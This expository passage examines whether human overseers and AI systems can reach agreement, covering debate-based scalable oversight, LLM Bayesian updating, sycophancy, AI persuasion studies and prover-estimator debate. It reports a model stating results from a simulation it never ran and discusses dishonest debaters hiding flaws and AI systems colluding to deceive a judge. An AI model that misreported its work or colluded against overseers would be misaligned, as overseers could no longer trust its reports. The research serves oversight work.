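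The last two failures do no harm on their own, because an exact Bayesian who has all the system's evidence doesn't need its opinion. They matter once the system has evidence that Maya lacks, or has done calculations that she hasn't. She then has to decide how far to trust it, and a lie or a misplaced doubt can prevent the two from agreeing or lead her to the wrong conclusion. Several assumptions usually fail together, so an experiment in which an AI system changes people's minds rarely shows which failure was responsible.

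### Evidence that only one side has

An AI system may have read documents or run tests that its overseer has not seen. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides between them.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with *consultancy*, using language models in place of the human judge. In consultancy, a single consultant defends one answer and the judge can ask questions. The consultant had to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

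In some of their tasks, the advisers had an article that the judge could not see. They could quote from it, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. All but the weakest of the four judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or with no advice. But every judge did best when it read the article itself.

Sometimes the overseer knows more than the system. Maya can run the system many times on the same question, while the system in any one run has only its own answer. Suppose she starts with a 50% probability that the program is safe. She knows each run has a 90% chance of approving a safe program and a 60% chance of approving an unsafe one, independently of the other runs. A single approval raises her probability to 60%. Nine approvals in ten runs would raise it to 91%, but six in ten would lower it to 4%, because six is a typical result for an unsafe program.

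So Maya can reasonably disagree with a run that approved the program, and could persuade it by showing it the other nine answers. But rerunning the system won't expose a mistake it makes every time.

### Is there a prior to share?

Language models often give inconsistent answers in separate runs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related events. By the basic rules of probability, for instance, a film can't be more likely to get a review score of at least 95% than one of at least 90%. When each question had its own chat, the answers broke the rule being tested in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In those cases, someone could have used the model's own odds to build a set of bets on which the model was certain to lose money overall.

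The models broke the rules much less often when they answered all the related questions in one chat. Gemini 2.5 Pro then broke them in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 in one of 30.

Maya and the system can share a prior only if the system has one. It may not have one across chats, since no single set of probabilities would produce those answers. Within a chat it comes much closer to having one, but its starting beliefs then depend partly on its instructions.

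In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known points of science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They instructed the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to start with either a true or a false general belief about the topic. After the debates, the judge's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was given the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was given the false one.

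Different priors alone would not easily explain this. People who agree on how strong an argument is should shift their beliefs in the same direction when they hear it, as Amy and Bill do after each test. The two groups of judges probably also interpreted the arguments differently. Other models responded differently. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, accuracy among those with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

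If Maya and the system have different priors, Nayebi's bounds suggest that they could take far too long to find a common one by exchanging opinions.

### How exactly do language models update?

Filbry and colleagues also tested how well models revise their beliefs. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They told the models the prior and how likely each result was for each class, so finding the right posterior only required calculation.

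When they answered without reasoning first, all five models drifted far from the correct posterior within a few experiments, and they ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian did. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and most of their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

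A harder version had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but sometimes reported results from one it had not run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian benchmark. A system with the right tools can therefore update almost exactly when someone gives it the prior and the likelihoods, but Maya's question about the program includes neither.

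*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable language models follow Bayes' rule more closely. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' belief updating gets worse over long interactions. It also reports that, in early rounds, beliefs inferred from the models' internal workings followed Bayes' rule better than the probabilities the models stated.

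In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model gave posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, as people had done in an earlier experiment. This was an easy test because the likelihood ratio was infinite in 99% of GPT-4o's answers and 96% of Claude's. An infinite ratio means that the model treated the evidence as conclusive, and Bayes' rule then gives certainty for any prior above zero.

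Models can also be too quick to adopt the user's opinion, a failing known as *sycophancy*. *BASIL* (2025) proposes measuring it by comparing a model's change of opinion with the change that Bayes' rule requires. The comparison is useful because a user's opinion is sometimes evidence, so not every move towards it is a mistake.

A system that updates badly can disagree with Maya, but when they have the same evidence, it can persuade her only if her own updating is inexact.

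### Judges who see the same material

In Kenton and colleagues' other tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw all the information. Judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, but not clearly better than with no advice. Debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, while the weakest judge did worse with it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. This case comes closest to equal information, because the judge had the same questions and abilities as the debaters. Debate would not have changed an exact Bayesian's accuracy.

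Carro and colleagues also used no hidden text in their debates. They asked each judge for an answer before and after the advice, and each of their 507 human participants took part in one of five formats. The AI judges in this table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Advice | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
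| Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes in the first and fourth rows could be due to chance. People improved after a debate, but they started ten points lower than the group with one adviser, so they had more room to improve. They were not experts, and the debaters could tell them facts they didn't know, so their improvement may have come from new evidence as well as better reasoning. Gemma, a small model, did no better than guessing after reading the debates.

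*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual puzzles in which the judge had everything needed to check an answer. A stronger model proposed a solution and defended it to a weaker judge. In the debate version, a critic also read the solution and decided for itself whether to agree. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well they identify right and wrong answers.

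For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points, although one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs hardly changed (+1.4 and −0.2 points). Critics helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, for example by naming an input on which a program failed. Finn helped Ella in the same way when he gave her the factors of 8,633. The judge already had the information needed to find the error but had not searched for it.

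A critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge also checked its objections. In the two critic-judge pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at this. These judges also checked solutions much less often once they had a critic's opinion, and tended to treat that opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

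### What persuasion experiments leave open

Much of the evidence on how AI systems change people's minds comes from politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 19,000 conversations in which people or AI systems tried to persuade someone. On British policy questions, the AI systems moved opinions about 14 percentage points further than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters moved them 8.3 points further, or 9.7 after practising against the AI, and professional canvassers 6.9. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers by 7 pence.

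The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held them to human speeds and message lengths, the systems made about 12 and only matched the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

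*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and others with almost 77,000 participants, also linked persuasion to the number of claims. The researchers assigned the models' instructions at random, so the link could not come from more persuadable people choosing more informative conversations. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

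In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford sees the 2025 results as good news because the models persuaded people with facts and arguments instead of psychological tricks. Stafford also expects people to stop trusting models that prove unreliable, but the 2026 experiments cast some doubt on this. Whether listeners thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

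These results don't establish that an AI system can persuade people who already have its information. Most participants probably didn't know many of the 37 claims, and an exact Bayesian would also change their mind after hearing new facts from a source that seemed reliable. To test this, researchers could give listeners all the facts first and then measure how much the conversation changed their views. The closest evidence is that the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

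In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally over eight weeks. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

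That open conversation moved supporters of a basic income against it by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. An exact Bayesian who knew that the chatbot would oppose whatever view they held would not expect to move towards the chatbot's side on average. Participants may not have known this, so some of the movement could reflect reasonable trust. But one would also expect this movement from listeners who, like the naive Ella, don't allow for how a speaker selects arguments.

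The covert arguments had little effect partly because 40% of the users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If those users were unaffected, the effect on the others was about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Maya would not be protected in this way, because she has asked the system about the same program it might mislead her about.

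Persuasion fades over time, but that would not help Maya either, because she has to decide about the program now. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, an initial AI effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

### Trusting the adviser

In the agreement theorems, each side knows how the other reasons, but Maya can't tell from an answer whether the system reasoned carefully, ran a simulation or invented its results. If it also has evidence that she lacks, they will keep disagreeing if she trusts it too little, and she will accept its mistakes if she trusts it too much.

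Even copies of the same model can give each other's opinions the wrong weight. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed the copies to hold different beliefs, and had them read the same debate and then discuss it. Another copy's vote therefore added no evidence about the claim, but copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority.

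Copies of the same model gave up a correct minority view more often than an incorrect one. When a panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% on panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

Honesty is also hard to judge. Kenton and colleagues studied cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen. On the text questions with no hidden article, it chose correctly 84% of the time, but judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. If developers trained a system on these verdicts, they would reward its mistakes as well as its correct answers. When an opponent argued the other side, judges recognised many more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

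A report can also be wrong without intent to deceive, as Gemini's invented simulation was. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a model's explanation may leave out factors that influenced its answer. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, assesses how AI systems may become harder to audit and monitor, drawing on sources that include 25 expert interviews and a literature review.

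### Arguments too long to check

If Maya can't check the whole argument that the program is safe, she might ask a second AI system to find its weakest step. In *recursive debate*, one system breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other chooses one to challenge. They repeat this until a human can judge the remaining claim directly. But a dishonest system can choose the smaller claims so that nobody can find the false one.

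*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Alice and Bob are AI systems, and Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. Both systems can run a quick test to establish, almost for certain, that the number isn't prime, but neither has a practical way to find the factors.

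Alice divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one claim is false, and Bob, who must choose one to challenge, has only a one in ten chance of picking it. Alice then splits the range he chose into ten more, and so on. By the time the range is small enough for a person to check, it will almost certainly contain no factor, and Alice will win.

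*Prover-estimator debate* gives Bob an easier task. He estimates the probability that each claim is true, here 90%, instead of finding the false one. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his figure is too high or too low. Suppose she picks one at random and says 90% is too low. If the truth came out immediately, she would gain 0.1 points nine times in ten and lose 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero. In the actual procedure, the systems settle most of these bets using Bob's probabilities in the next round, and a human judgment settles the last one.

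Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice follows, Bob has a strategy that prevents her from profiting, on average, by hiding a flaw. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but the amount he needs does not depend on how hard the hidden flaw is to find. They also proved that an honest Alice can win if she can answer every smaller question she raises and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about individual steps cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

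For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and each of those studies has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that errors overturn the majority is then at most 4%, however the errors are related. An argument with 100 essential steps is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two errors occur together, the argument is certain to contain an error. When Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the procedure rejects it because it can't distinguish those arguments from dishonest ones.

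Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability in 2026 after finding an error in the main theorem. With the new definition, they proved that if Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it, in equilibrium Alice answers almost all questions correctly.

The guarantee requires strict conditions, though. Suppose an argument has three levels of smaller questions, and doubts can grow at most fourfold at each level, as in the drug example. To guarantee that Alice is right at least 95% of the time, both conditions on her must hold for all but about one question in 25,600. The bound on Bob's computation then includes a factor of about 655 million. The theorem also assumes that the human answers the last small question correctly.

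### What each remedy restores

Sharing evidence restores the first assumption, and in Kenton and colleagues' tasks with a hidden article it worked better than any form of advice. But it doesn't remove a difference in priors, and it may give Maya more evidence than she can use. If the system gives her a million lines of test results, she and the system will have the same evidence, but she won't have worked out what follows from it. The system can then persuade her by choosing which lines to point out.

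Checkable arguments make up for some of the reasoning an overseer hasn't done, even if the system is dishonest. Zhang and colleagues calculated how safely an overseer can accept a claim after a series of small checks. She accepts only if every check succeeds, and each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the system responds. A question that only asks for clarification can guide later checks but doesn't count as evidence.

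How well random checks catch errors depends heavily on the task. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most about 3% of the time. But if a conference schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, checking one requirement at random finds the problem only 1% of the time. Bringing the chance of missing it below 5% would take 299 such checks, with repeats allowed.

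Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker, but if the person makes a mistake on 1% of checks, they have only a 37% chance of getting through all 100 without one. Maya faces a similar problem if she tests the program on random inputs. If it fails on one input in a million, it will pass a thousand tests 99.9% of the time.

An opposing adviser can point out what the first one omitted and do some of the checking that the judge hasn't done, but this doesn't give the judge and the advisers a common prior. The exchange needn't be long, since Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first statement provided almost all the benefit. But the critic has to be a real opponent. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, and two copies of one model may share a blind spot. Replacing the judge may not help much, because the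 models that Cheng and You trained to persuade one model also became more persuasive to others.

A record of calibration can partly replace common knowledge of rationality, because Maya doesn't have to know how the system reasons if she knows how often it has been right. If only 60% of the programs it rated 90% likely to be safe turned out to be safe, she can treat its next "90%" as 60%. With enough known outcomes, she doesn't need to share its prior either, just as the doctor and the diagnostic model don't need a shared prior if they satisfy conversation calibration.

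Judges' confidence can also be informative. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people were right 61% of the time after a debate. They were right 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but only 28% of answers reached that level.

An adviser's track record is useful only if the next question resembles the earlier ones. People can most easily build a record from questions whose answers they can check, but they most need advice on the questions they can't check. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions their adviser got wrong were harder than average for both the adviser and the judge. If so, a record built on easier questions would have overstated the adviser's reliability on the hard ones.
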